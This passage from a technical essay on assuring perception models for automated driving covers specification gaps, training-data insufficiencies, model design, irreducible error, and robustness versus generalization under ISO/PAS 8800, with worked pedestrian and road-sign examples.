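Burton's countermeasure during design is a balanced training set, measured by how much of a model of the operational design domain (ODD) the data cover. This works only for conditions in that model, so a team that left out wild boar would still overlook them. For missed objects, Burton therefore also lists a comparison with other sensors during operation.

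### Uncertain surroundings and conflicting objectives

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi (2026) tie specification insufficiency to uncertainty about the environment and to conflicting objectives. Earlier work describes both problems. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) argues that more automation in an open environment, together with AI, produces emergent complexity, which leads to uncertainty in the assurance process, particularly for the risks that ISO 21448 addresses.

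If nobody knows how often children run out from between parked cars in the districts where a car will drive, the developers have to guess how quickly the detector must respond to a partly visible person. Tests may later show with great confidence that the detector meets this requirement, but the requirement is still based on a guess. Running the same kind of test on more images makes the result more certain without making the requirement more likely to be right.

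Objectives conflict when a model cannot satisfy two reasonable requirements at once. In the chain described earlier, the model gave a person in a black coat a score of 0.2, and the post-processing discarded everything below 0.5. Lowering the limit to 0.15 would keep that detection, but the system would also report more shadows and advertising posters as pedestrians. Hawkins warns that stopping for objects that are not there increases the potential for rear-end collisions. If the specification only requires the car to detect pedestrians, whoever sets the limit decides how many false alarms are acceptable, perhaps without knowing that this is a safety decision.

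Burton treats safety assurance as an optimization between competing goals. In pedestrian detection, a model that misses fewer people but raises occasional false alarms may be preferable, because a miss can be more dangerous and is harder to detect in post-processing. Burton expects that many applications will need lower expectations to reach a convincing safety argument, such as fewer permitted scenarios or a function that is available less often.

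### Whether a perception specification can be complete

The claim that nobody can write a complete specification for perception is true in one sense: nobody can list the correct output for every possible image. Burton's contract starts from this fact. But ordinary software does not need such a list. The specification of a sorting program can say that the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order, which defines the correct result for every possible list.

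The guarantees in Burton's contract are similar, but they may allow limited errors on individual inputs. A guarantee such as "Report every person within 40 metres after at most 19 missed images" applies even to images that nobody has taken yet. A requirement should therefore be more specific than "detect pedestrians", even when the list of outputs is incomplete.

The comparison with sorting does not hold for the term "person", because a computer can check whether numbers are in ascending order but needs another perception system or a human label to check whether an image contains a person. People will also disagree about some images, such as a reflection in a shop window or a child inside a cardboard costume. The constraint avoids listing the outputs, but some of the semantic gap remains in the meaning of terms such as "person".

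Developers can avoid some of these terms by describing the danger physically. A requirement to report any solid object taller than 30 centimetres on the car's path would cover pedestrians, mannequins and wild boar without naming them, but it would also make the car brake for an empty cardboard box. The car must still classify some objects, for example to distinguish a child at the kerb, who may run into the road, from a bollard. A physical constraint can therefore set a minimum, but it cannot replace the rest of the specification.

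The assumptions are harder to complete than the constraints because they have to describe the car's surroundings. For a motorway function with a fixed speed limit and no overtaking, a team can hope to list the relevant conditions and have the car check most of them. For a function that drives in a city for ten years, the argument of Burton and colleagues is strong, because the list would have to include vehicles that nobody has invented yet. The argument is conceptual and does not measure how much a good team would leave out or how often the omissions would cause harm.

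Hawkins reports that one objective of clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 is a "complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements" that is sufficient to ensure AI safety. Sufficiency is a lower bar than a full description of the world. Each refined requirement must trace back to a source, such as a safety requirement from the encompassing system, a critical scenario or a root cause of an insufficiency. These links help a reviewer find requirements that have no source and known dangers that no requirement covers, but not dangers that nobody has thought of.

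Some of those dangers appear only after the cars are on the road. Abbaspour and colleagues list functional insufficiencies found during operation among the inputs that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for deriving requirements. According to Hawkins, developers must also tell the team responsible for the larger system when the AI system meets its requirements in only part of the input space. In the low-sun example, the AI team would report that it cannot guarantee detection when the sun is less than ten degrees above the horizon. The vehicle team could then reduce the speed in those conditions, add a radar or switch the function off.

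## Insufficient training data and model design

A team can write a good specification and still build a poor detector. If the specification for the braking camera covers wheelchair users, night driving and a distance of 40 metres, the team still has to record wheelchair users at night and choose a neural network that can learn from the recordings. Burton traces insufficiencies in a trained model to limitations in its training data or architecture. Either can cause the detector to miss the same pedestrian, and a team that fixes the wrong one may see little improvement.

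Training data encode the requirements on the model (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, *Sufficiency of training data*). The University of York's *Data suitability*, which uses pedestrian detection as its example, states that data reflect the intended function when they do not under-sample relevant content and contain no unintended correlations. More images and more variety can improve a network but don't guarantee safe behaviour.

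### Missing and rare cases

Errors caused by a gap in the data usually occur on the cases the data doesn't cover, so a team can predict many of them by examining the dataset. Visage Technologies' *Dataset Insufficiencies in ADAS*, a blog post on advanced driver assistance systems from a company that sells computer vision development, does this for BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. BDD100K has categories for cars, trucks, buses, riders, bikes and motorcycles, but none for tractors or kick scooters, even though some images show people on kick scooters.

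A detector trained on these categories might classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. If the prediction software then assumes a walking speed of 5 km/h, it predicts that the person will move about 3 metres in two seconds. At 20 km/h the scooter covers 11 metres, which may be enough to reach the car's lane. Visage Technologies notes that a missing category is a defect only if the ODD includes the object. A motorway function may never encounter a kick scooter, while a function for rural roads needs a tractor category.

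Missing combinations of conditions are easier to overlook than missing categories. BDD100K contains plenty of night images, but most of them show clear weather, so rain and snow at night are under-represented. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 images has 40,000 night scenes and 10,000 rain scenes. Both totals look ample, but the number of rainy night scenes could be anything from zero to 10,000. If it is 50, the detector has been trained on very few images of headlights reflected in a wet road, and the team should expect errors in those conditions even before testing.

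No team can collect real images for every combination of conditions. Hawkins's road sign example has 1,728 combinations, and its dataset has about 52,000 images covering 43 classes of sign. Showing each class under each combination would take 74,304 images with one sign each, including impossible combinations. Even then the model would have only one example per case, and Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images for internal testing.

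Cases that are present but rare cause a different problem, which comes from the way training adds up the loss. Suppose a dataset contains 99,500 pedestrians on foot and 500 wheelchair users. A small change to the parameters lowers the loss by 0.01 for each person on foot and raises it by 1.5 for each wheelchair user:

99,500 × (−0.01) + 500 × 1.5 = −995 + 750 = −245

The total loss falls, so the training program keeps the change, even though the model is now much worse at finding wheelchair users. With 5,000 wheelchair users in the training data, the same change would raise the total loss by 6,505 and the program would reject it. The average detection rate barely shows this decline, because wheelchair users make up only 0.5% of the people counted. A team has to calculate the rate for each group separately to see the decline.

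Hawkins's road sign example merges warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife into one class because they were too rare in the data, and it uses only some of the speed limit signs because they were too common. Heavy rain was also too rare. Hawkins adds artificial images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog.

Each remedy has a drawback. Once the deer and toad sign classes are merged, the model can no longer tell the two signs apart, which matters only if the car should respond to them differently. A model trained on artificial rain learns what the generator produces, which may not match real rain, so the team needs real images of heavy rain to test whether detection has improved. Hawkins checks a random sample of the generated images for relevance and accuracy, which catches obvious mistakes but can't show whether the network responds to artificial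 and real rain in the same way.

Filling one gap in a dataset can open another. Visage Technologies notes that if a team collects several thousand images of kick scooters, most may show dry, sunny days because people prefer to ride then. The dataset would meet its target for scooters but become less balanced across weather conditions.

### Misleading correlations

A dataset can contain every required case in sufficient numbers and still teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a team records most of its pedestrians at zebra crossings, because crossings are where a parked recording car meets many people quickly. The 10,000 images break down as follows:

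| | Zebra crossing in the image | No zebra crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4,750 | 250 |
| No pedestrian | 250 | 4,750 |

A model that looks only for white stripes gives the right answer in 9,500 of the 10,000 images. The loss function has no term that penalizes using stripes as evidence. A real network would probably learn to use both stripes and human shapes, relying most on stripes where the shapes are hard to see.

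The errors are again predictable. The model will tend to miss people who step into the road away from a crossing, and to report people at empty crossings. If half the pedestrians on a real route cross elsewhere, a model that relied wholly on stripes would miss that half, but it would still score 95% on a test set taken from the training recordings.

To find the problem, a team can calculate the error rate for each of the four cells instead of for the whole table. In this example, the miss rate is 0% at crossings and 100% elsewhere. The method works only if the dataset records the attributes involved. If the recording car always had its wipers on when it filmed cyclists, but no one noted the wipers, the team cannot calculate separate error rates for wipers on and off.

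The remedy is to break the correlation by collecting recordings of people away from crossings and of crossings without people. More recordings from the same places would enlarge the dataset but leave the correlation as strong as before. ISO's August 2024 draft lists "Verifying feature selection" among the training measures in Annex G, alongside maps that highlight which parts of an image influenced the output. The heading suggests a check on whether the model uses the right evidence, but it doesn't establish how ISO wants the check done.

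### The dataset safety analysis in clause 11.4.3

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses such shortcomings in clause 11, particularly clause 11.4.3, "Dataset safety analysis". According to ISO's contents list, that clause runs to about six pages, more than any other step in the dataset life cycle. Its list of data insufficiencies is in the paid text. Hawkins, a member of the British committee that mirrors ISO's work, reports that developers must identify potential insufficiencies in the dataset, their root causes and their potential to violate an AI safety requirement. Developers must then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate these insufficiencies.

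Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, list nine safety properties of datasets and refer to ISO/PAS 8800 for the full explanations. The absence of each property suggests a kind of insufficiency. The table below makes that inference, with constructed examples except for completeness and independence, where the examples come from the paper:

| Property | Example of its absence | Can it make the model wrong? |
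|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No night images, although the car drives at night | Yes |
| Representativeness | Mostly motorway images for a car that also drives in cities | Yes |
| Accuracy | Boxes that extend well beyond the pedestrian | Yes |
| Correctness | A wheelchair user with the label "bicycle" | Yes |
| Integrity | Files that a faulty transfer has damaged | Yes |
| Temporality | Street scenes from before electric scooters were common | Yes |
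| Independence | Neighbouring video frames in the training and test sets | No, but it makes test results too good |
| Traceability | No record of which camera took an image | No, but it hinders repair |
| Verifiability | A requirement for "enough" children, with no number | No, but it hinders checking |

Only some of these properties concern the causes of AI errors. Independence affects the evidence of how well a model performs. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets used to train models that draw road maps. In each dataset, the same places appear in the training, validation and test sets. When the researchers split the data so that no place appeared in more than one set, performance dropped significantly. The original split had hidden how weak the models were in unfamiliar places. The new results also cast doubt on some earlier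 conclusions about which model designs work best.

Hawkins uses a shorter set of criteria for the road sign data, consisting of relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Balance is not among the nine properties, and it can conflict with representativeness. For example, wheelchair users are rare on the road, so a balanced dataset contains far more of them than a representative one. Hawkins says the development data should be balanced so that the model learns the rare classes, but considers it undesirable to balance the verification data in the same way. The verification set in the example also has extra images of extreme conditions, so its failure rate would not match the rate on the road unless the team weighted the images.

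Abbaspour and colleagues propose four established methods for the analysis and apply them to dataset requirements, design and implementation. For the missing night pedestrians, they would work as follows:

- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) takes a requirement such as "the dataset contains pedestrians at night" and applies guide words to it. "No" leads to the case without any night pedestrians, "less" to the case with too few, and "wrong" to mistaken labels. The method depends on expert judgement and takes a lot of work.
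- Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard, such as a missed pedestrian, and works back to causes such as a lack of examples. It cannot start from a hazard that nobody has named.
- Failure mode and effects analysis starts from one item or process step, such as the selection of video clips, and follows the consequences of its failure. Because it takes failures one at a time, it may miss interactions, and a shortage of rainy nights is an interaction between weather and time of day.
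- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control actions, including those in the training process. It finds interactions better but produces many scenarios, which are hard to rank.

The requirements derived from such an analysis also need care. One example in the paper requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated. This check correctly rejects a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated. But it accepts a set of 12,500 annotated images even if they all show a sunny afternoon, because the requirement, though easy to verify, doesn't measure coverage.

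Another requirement limits the occlusion of pedestrians in the dataset to 70%, and the test rejects a sample at 70.1%. The limit may keep out images in which annotators can only guess a person's position, but it also removes pedestrians just emerging from behind a parked van, whom a braking system has the least time to detect. Unless a separate requirement covers these cases, a training dataset that passes the check will lack them.

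### Resolution and small objects

Having enough training images does not help if the network receives too little detail from each one. Engineers often shrink camera images before the network processes them because computation grows with the number of pixels. A 1,920 by 1,080 image has nine times as many pixels as a 640 by 360 image.

Hawkins requires the detector to find stop signs within 80 metres of the vehicle. Suppose the camera has a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees and the sign is 75 centimetres wide. The width of the sign in pixels is:

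w = f × S / d

S is the real width, d is the distance, and f is the focal length in pixels, which follows from the image width and the field of view. For the full image, f is 960 / tan 30° ≈ 1,663, so at 80 metres the sign is about 16 pixels wide, compared with about 5 in the smaller image. Many detectors summarize an image in cells, and if the finest cells measure 8 by 8 pixels, the whole sign in the smaller image fits inside one.

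If the network needs a sign to be 16 pixels wide, it can find the sign from 78 metres in the full image but only from 26 metres in the smaller one. In the braking calculation for a wet road, a car at 50 km/h needed 31 metres to stop. With the smaller image, the car would therefore stop too late for every stop sign at that speed, and adding more distant signs to the training data would not change this.

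A team can use the full image and pay for a larger computer, or it can run the network on both the small image and a full-resolution section around the horizon, where distant signs appear. A section of 640 by 360 pixels covers only the middle 22 degrees of the view but has as many pixels as the small image, so the two runs together need about twice the computation of the small image alone, while the full image needs nine times as much. A distant sign on a bend would fall outside the section.

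Compression can also remove detail before the network receives the image. Abbaspour and colleagues report that developers can often compress image datasets substantially without a measurable loss of accuracy, and recommend additional tests on rare safety-critical cases. As with wheelchair users, average accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of compression because small, distant objects may contribute little to it.

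### Capacity, loss function and training settings

A model's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, which generally increases with the number of parameters. A network with too little capacity may learn the outline of an upright adult, which fits most pedestrians, but lack the parameters to also represent a child bending down to pick up a ball. If the capacity is too large for the available data, the network can memorize its training images instead of learning what they have in common.

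The model's performance on its training images helps to distinguish insufficient data from poor model design. If the model misses crouching children even in those images, the likely causes are its capacity, its resolution or the weight given to these children in training. If it detects them there but misses other crouching children, it probably needs more varied examples. This test gives only a first indication, because wrong labels and defects in the training code can produce similar symptoms.

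The loss function determines which errors training prioritizes. In its simplest form, it penalizes a missed pedestrian at 10 metres as much as one at 70 metres, although the nearer one is far more urgent for the braking function. It also penalizes a missed person and a false alarm equally unless the developers weight them differently. Weights also fix the wheelchair example. If each wheelchair user counts ten times, the loss for these 500 people rises by 7,500 instead of 750, so the training program does not make the harmful change.

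Developers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the step size or the number of passes through the data. Burton includes them, with the data and the architecture, in the machine learning system that a safety case has to cover. Developers usually pick the values that score best on a separate development set. If that set lacks night images, they choose settings that work best by day, so the gap in the data also weakens the design.

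Hawkins takes a perception network from an autonomous truck and continues training it for road signs. This approach, called transfer learning, saves much of the computation, and Hawkins argues that the driving scenes are similar enough for the old parameters to be a good starting point. But one of the data requirements in the same example is that images reflect the camera's position on the vehicle, and a truck's camera probably sits higher than a car's. A team that relies on transfer learning should therefore test whether the scenes are similar enough in the new vehicle, for instance with signs close to the road surface.

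### Models that pass the same test

Training usually starts from random parameter values and presents the images in random order, so training the same network twice on the same data produces two different models. Both may pass every test and still make different mistakes on the road. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data. They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random starting point. The classifiers scored almost the same on the standard test set, but their scores differed much more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones.

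The experiment used classifiers for everyday photographs, so it cannot show how large the effect is in a driving function, but the same reasoning applies. In the zebra crossing example, a model that uses stripes 95% of the time and a model that recognizes people could get similar scores, and the random starting point could determine which one the team gets.

In the road sign example, Hawkins trains many candidate models and keeps those with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its reports are right, and how well its bounding boxes fit the signs. The choice among the remaining models depends on the trade-off between missed signs and false alarms.

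A separate test then measures how much artificial haze the chosen model tolerates. The model keeps the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Such a test can separate models with equal average scores, but it is most useful when a team runs it on all the surviving candidates, not only the chosen one. The test covers only haze, so two models that tolerate it equally well may still behave differently in low sun.

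An underspecified process complicates root cause analysis. If one model fails on the road and another that differs only in its random initialisation does not, it is more accurate to say that the data, architecture and tests together left the behaviour open than to blame the data or architecture alone. The team can then add images or tests that rule out the failing model, or build in a constraint that holds for every random initialisation.

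### When images and network design can replace each other

Architecture can build in knowledge that the network would otherwise have to learn from data. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so once it has learned to recognize a pedestrian on the left, it can largely recognize one on the right. A network without shared filters would need training images of pedestrians in each position. If a detector fails at the right edge of the image, the team could either collect more images of pedestrians there or change the network.

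A filter that responds to a sign 60 pixels wide doesn't automatically respond to the same sign at 15 pixels. Developers can address this through the data, by adding resized copies of their training images, or through the model design, by combining the network's coarse and fine layers.

More often, a team needs both changes. Suppose it trains two networks on two datasets and measures how many night pedestrians in dark clothes each combination misses:

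| | 500 night images | 5,000 night images |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 30% | 26% |
| Large network | 29% | 12% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The small network lacks the capacity to use the extra images, and the large network memorizes the first 500. A team that starts with the small network and only collects more images gains 4 percentage points and might conclude that the data were adequate. If it only enlarges the network, it gains 1 point and might conclude that the design was adequate. Making both changes gains 18 points. Varying one factor at a time would not reveal this, so a fair test of the cause needs all four combinations of dataset and network size.

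Cost often decides which remedy a team tries first. Visage Technologies cites an estimate that one recording car can generate up to 40 terabytes of raw data in a day, and someone must transfer, select and annotate it. A larger network requires no new recordings, but it requires either more computing power in every car sold or techniques such as quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits and can reduce accuracy.

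More data and a better model design each have limits. A network can't learn about wild boar from images without boar, whatever its architecture, and additional images of a distant stop sign can't restore pixels that the software has discarded. Weighting the loss function is a design change that can partly compensate for scarce data. It can give 500 wheelchair users as much influence on training as 5,000 would have, but it adds no new people, chairs, coats or streets to the training data.

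### Error that neither remedy removes

Some images do not contain the answer. Suppose the camera records 1,000 dim upright shapes on unlit roads, of which 200 are people and 800 are shadows, and the pixels of the two groups are indistinguishable. The model has to give all 1,000 the same score p. With the usual logarithmic loss, the average loss is:

−0.2 · log p − 0.8 · log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 0.2, the share of people among the shapes. The person in the black coat received this score, which was below the post-processing threshold of 0.5. The low score might therefore result from too few training images, a weak network, or a correct estimate based on what the camera could see.

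If the team adds 600 images of people of this kind, the training data contain 800 people and 800 shadows, and the best score rises to 0.5. Weighting each of the original 200 people four times has the same effect. The post-processing then keeps every detection, so the system misses none of the 200 people on the road but also reports 800 shadows as people. The model is no better at telling people from shadows, and its scores are no longer calibrated, because only 20% of the detections with a score of 0.5 are real.

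Statisticians call the remaining error the irreducible error. If η(x) is the probability that image x shows a person, the lowest possible error rate for a yes-or-no answer is the average of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). For the 1,000 shapes this is 20%, and no dataset or architecture can lower it with the same pixels.

Irreducible error depends on the input. A shape may be ambiguous in a single frame but visibly walking in a sequence of ten, so a network that processes sequences would avoid an error that no single-image network can. Likewise, the stop sign's width of 5 pixels in the shrunken image is a limitation of the design, because the camera recorded the sign at 16 pixels. It would be a sensor limitation only if the camera itself recorded 5.

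Inspecting a trained model does not show how much of its error is irreducible. If the miss rate stops falling as engineers add both images and capacity, and people cannot find the pedestrian in the same images either, the images probably lack the information needed to detect the pedestrian. This evidence is not conclusive, since a network can sometimes use faint differences that people overlook, and the miss rate may have stopped falling only because the new images resemble the old ones.

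At that point the remedy is outside the model. Abbaspour and colleagues list low light and bad weather as weaknesses of cameras. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, works at night, but its sparse measurements can miss small objects, and it performs poorly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow. Radar measures range and speed, so it could distinguish a walking person from a shadow. Radar would not help if a wall hid a child from every sensor, so the car has to approach such places slowly enough to stop.

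The AI team also has to report such limits to the vehicle team, as in the low-sun example. If the camera cannot reliably find people in dark clothes beyond 30 metres on unlit roads, the vehicle team could limit the speed there to 45 km/h. From that speed, the car in the wet-road calculation stops in about 26 metres.

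## Robustness and generalization

A detector generalizes badly if it works on its training images but misses people on real roads. It lacks robustness if its output changes sharply between two nearly identical images. Both are insufficiencies of the trained model that originate earlier in development, for example in gaps in the data or the choice of a network that is too small.

### The generalization gap

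Machine learning researchers measure generalization with the generalization gap, which is the expected error in operation minus the error on the training data:

gap = E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)] − (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

ℓ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. E is the average over all inputs x the car meets in its ODD, weighted by how often each occurs. The sum runs over the N training examples, as in the formula for training.

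Suppose the braking camera's model misses 2% of pedestrians in its training images and 9% on the road. The gap is 7 percentage points. Since nobody can measure the 9% exactly, a team uses a held-out test set as a substitute. If the model misses 3% of pedestrians in the test set, the gap has two parts:

9% − 2% = (3% − 2%) + (9% − 3%)

The 1-point gap between training and test performance arises because the model has memorized details of its training images. The 6-point gap between test and on-road performance comes from differences between the recordings and the road, such as more driving at dusk or on unfamiliar streets. More images from the same recording drives could shrink the first gap but would leave the second largely unchanged. A team that evaluates the model only on the test set will not detect the second gap.

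A detector can have a small generalization gap and still perform poorly. A model that misses 30% of pedestrians in training and 31% on the road has a gap of only 1 percentage point. A safety requirement therefore has to limit the error in operation, while the gap helps to explain where that error comes from.

The gap can also differ between parts of the ODD. Burton points out that a model can overfit in some parts, meaning that it memorizes its examples, and underfit in others, meaning that it fails to learn even those examples. In invented numbers:

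| | Missed in training images | Missed on the road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1% | 8% | 7 points |
| Fog | 25% | 26% | 1 point |

The model misses three times as many people in fog as in clear weather, although the gap alone makes it look better in fog. As with the crouching children, the errors in clear weather probably come from the training data, and those in fog from the model design.

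### Local robustness

Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one input. A model f is locally robust at an image x if its output stays within a tolerance δ for every image x′ within a small distance ε of x:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

The function d measures the distance between two images, such as the largest change in any pixel value. Suppose ε is 4 grey levels on a 256-level scale and δ is a change of 0.1 in the detection score. If sensor noise changes the pixels by at most 3 levels and the score for a pedestrian falls from 0.55 to 0.30, the model is not robust at that image.

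No team can test every x′. In a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each of the roughly 6.2 million values can take up to nine settings within 4 levels, so the number of neighbouring images has about 5.9 million digits. Burton therefore describes local robustness with a lower and an upper bound. A proof might show that no change of up to 2 levels breaks the output, while a search finds a change of 5 levels that does. The largest safe ε is then at least 2 but less than 5.

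The definition of robustness does not include the right answer y, so a model that reports an empty road for every image is perfectly robust but useless. The generalization gap takes the right answers into account but does not compare an image with its neighbours.

To test robustness against fog, engineers need a distance that measures the strength of the fog instead of the change in pixels. A simple haze model mixes each pixel with white. At a half-and-half mix, the grey level of a dark coat rises by 108 levels, from 40 to 148. The hazy image is then far outside the 4-level neighbourhood, although it shows the same person at the same place.

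Hawkins uses such a distance in the haze test of the road sign detector. The test relies on DeepCert, which combines testing with formal verification. It measures how performance over a set of images changes with haze, so a detector can pass even if its detections of individual signs flicker.

### Two detectors with the same average accuracy

Suppose a team tests two detectors on 10,000 video images, each showing one pedestrian. Fog appears in 1,000 of the images. Detector A was trained only on clear-weather images, and it finds every pedestrian in clear weather and none in fog. Detector B was trained on both kinds of weather, but its score drops below the threshold in every tenth image of a video, including the training videos. Fog is as common on the road as in the test.

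| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found overall | 90% | 90% |
| Pedestrians found in fog | 0% | 90% |
| Generalization gap | 10 points | 0 points |
| Longest run of misses in 300 foggy images | 300 | 1 |
| Output for neighbouring images | Stable, except where fog begins | Flickers |

Both detectors would meet a requirement of 90% average accuracy. In the earlier braking calculation, the car could tolerate 19 missed images in a row. Detector B stays far below that limit, but Detector A exceeds it in the first second of fog and keeps missing the person until the car reaches them.

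Post-processing can close the gaps in detector B's output by keeping every object on the list for three images after its last detection. The same rule does not help detector A, because in fog it never detects the object in the first place.

Other rules make detector B the worse choice. Many systems suppress false alarms by accepting an object only after several detections in a row. If the rule requires ten, detector B never gets a pedestrian accepted in any weather, because it never detects one more than nine times in a row. Detector A would still protect people on clear days. Therefore, neither poor robustness nor poor generalization is more dangerous in itself.

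### Behaviour and its causes

Detector A's failure in fog could have several causes, each requiring a different change. The team may have recorded only in clear weather. It may have collected fog images but shrunk them until faint outlines vanished. Or the specification may have left fog out of the input space, so nobody ordered recordings in fog.

The jumps in detector B's score could also have several causes. Annotators may have labelled a half-hidden person in one frame and skipped the same person in the next. The network may summarize the image in cells, so that the score rises and falls as a small figure crosses a cell boundary. The requirements may have limited only the average miss rate, so nobody looked for jumps.

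A team can change a model's robustness or generalization only indirectly, through choices such as adding images, changing a layer or rewriting a requirement. Neither property is therefore a root cause, if a root cause is defined as a shortcoming in development.

Burton's sample analysis of a pedestrian detector lists lack of generalization and lack of robustness as insufficiencies and gives their causes separately. Burton traces lack of generalization to under-specification in the case of missed pedestrians, and to a shift in the inputs after training in the case of false alarms. For the shift, Burton gives no remedy at design time, only the detection of unfamiliar inputs during operation.

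Burton and Herd (2023) trace the root causes of specification and performance insufficiencies to complexity and uncertainty. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi give poor robustness and poor generalization as examples of performance insufficiencies, which places both at the same step of the causal chain. Nolte and colleagues link the robustness problem to the difficulty of assuring properties of a model's input-output behaviour.

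The case is weaker for robustness than for generalization. Burton attributes a lack of robustness to how deep neural networks respond to minor changes in their inputs, which nearly restates the insufficiency. One explanation is that this sensitivity is a property of the technology, in which case the root cause would be the decision to use such a network without adequate protection. Burton allows for causes of this kind, saying that a chosen approach or architecture may be inherently unable to represent the required function.

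At the vehicle level, an engineer could correctly call a flickering detector the cause of late braking, just as a sensor failure is a fault at the level of the motor controller. Poor robustness causes errors further along the chain, but it is not a root cause, because the development team can still ask why the detector flickers.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* instead lists generalization, robustness, explainability, efficiency and plausibility side by side. This is a reasonable list of weaknesses to check, but it is less helpful for finding the causes of errors, since explainability concerns what people can understand about the model, and a model that is hard to explain can still give the right output.

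### Where ISO places the two properties

Two annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 cover this subject, both informative, meaning they give guidance but set no requirements. According to ISO's contents list, Annex D gives "Detailed considerations on safety-related properties of AI systems" in about two pages, and Annex H lists "Typical performance metrics for machine learning". The root cause classes are in a separate clause, 6.7.2, which suggests that ISO treats safety-related properties as something to achieve and measure, though that clause may also mention them.

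The free introduction gives two hints about which safety-related properties Annex D covers. It describes them as a subset of those in ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary standard for AI, and refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a report on the robustness of neural networks, for guidance on aspects relevant to them. Robustness is therefore very likely one of these properties. For generalization, the best public evidence is a vendor's account. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a blog post by an engineer at the software company Synopsys, names generalization, robustness and explainability as properties that developers consider when they derive requirements under clause 9.

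The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has a definition of robustness that is much broader than local robustness. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) quotes it as the ability of AI systems to maintain the performance their developers intended "under any circumstances". Under this definition, detector A's failure in fog is also a lack of robustness. ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 uses the AI definitions of ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with safety-specific ones, so a team should check clause 3 of ISO/PAS 8800 before it writes "robustness" into a safety case.

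Researchers use both "robustness" and "generalization" for performance in the same kind of weather. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) tests a detector on artificial fog and calls the result robustness. It then tests the detector on 442 samples of real fog, with visibility between 20 and 100 metres, and calls the result generalization.

Artificial fog leaves the scene unchanged, so researchers can isolate its effect by comparing the same street with and without it. The real samples are closer to operating conditions, but they come from a separate collection, recorded over more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe, so the roads and sensors may also differ. If a detector passes the artificial test and fails the real one, the artificial fog may be unrealistic, or something other than fog may be causing the failures.

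ISO's August 2024 draft also separates the remedies in Annex G, which places the heading "Distributional shift and its mitigation" under the effects of data distributions and the heading "Robust learning" under training measures.

### Requirements that do not depend on the cause

Even if robustness and generalization are not root causes, a safety classification needs them because engineers can measure both before anyone knows why a model fails. For example, a team can require a detector to find 95% of pedestrians in fog, and test whether it does, without knowing whether its failures come from the data or the network.

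Hawkins applies this to the road sign detector. The robustness requirement extends the minimum precision of 0.90 to all the specified conditions, such as rain and fog. It doesn't refer to training images, but Hawkins derives from it the requirement to collect samples of every viable combination, so the required behaviour determines which images the team needs.

The test standard also specified only the detector's behaviour. Because fog was particularly difficult for the camera, the detector had to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. People outside the development team created the verification images, which included combinations known to be hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

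A requirement for robustness "under any circumstances" would be untestable. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* therefore asks developers to define which circumstances matter and what level of robustness is sufficient, and then splits the goal into smaller ones. Developers may argue, for example, that their use case does not need protection against deliberate manipulation, but a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application has to approve the argument. Another goal is that a counterfactual analysis, which examines how the output would change if the input were different, has found no previously unknown weaknesses. This goal is harder to verify because the analysis covers only the variations that someone thought to include.

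Burton requires an argument that the measured property correlates clearly with the remaining safety-relevant failures. Suppose a team doubles detector A's robustness figure, so that a proof covers pixel changes of up to 4 levels instead of 2, but the detector still misses everyone in fog. The improvement would support the argument about sensor noise but not the argument about fog.

### Measurements under weather and sensor noise

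To measure robustness, researchers usually corrupt clean recordings in software. The KITTI-C benchmark, an altered version of a public driving dataset, has 27 types of corruption for cameras and lidar. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* uses three of them: rain, fog and strong sunlight. The researchers train on clean data, test on corrupted data at five severity levels and report the average.

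Averaging a detector's precision over severity levels can hide the level at which it drops sharply. Suppose one detector's precision is 70%, 68%, 60%, 30% and 2% as fog thickens, and another's is 46% at every level. Both average 46%, but the first is much better in light fog, so it is the better choice if the car can recognize thick fog and hand over or stop. A vehicle team needs the results for each level to decide when the car should do so. Hawkins's haze limit of 0.5 is more useful for this decision than an average because it specifies how much haze the detector tolerates.

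*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests detectors that combine cameras and lidar. The clean data come from nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. The corruptions include fog, snow, motion blur and missing lidar beams, and some have light, moderate and heavy versions. Besides mean average precision (mAP), the researchers report the mean resilience rate, which compares performance on each of N corruptions with performance on clean data:

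mRR = (1/N) · Σ mAPᵢ / mAP_clean

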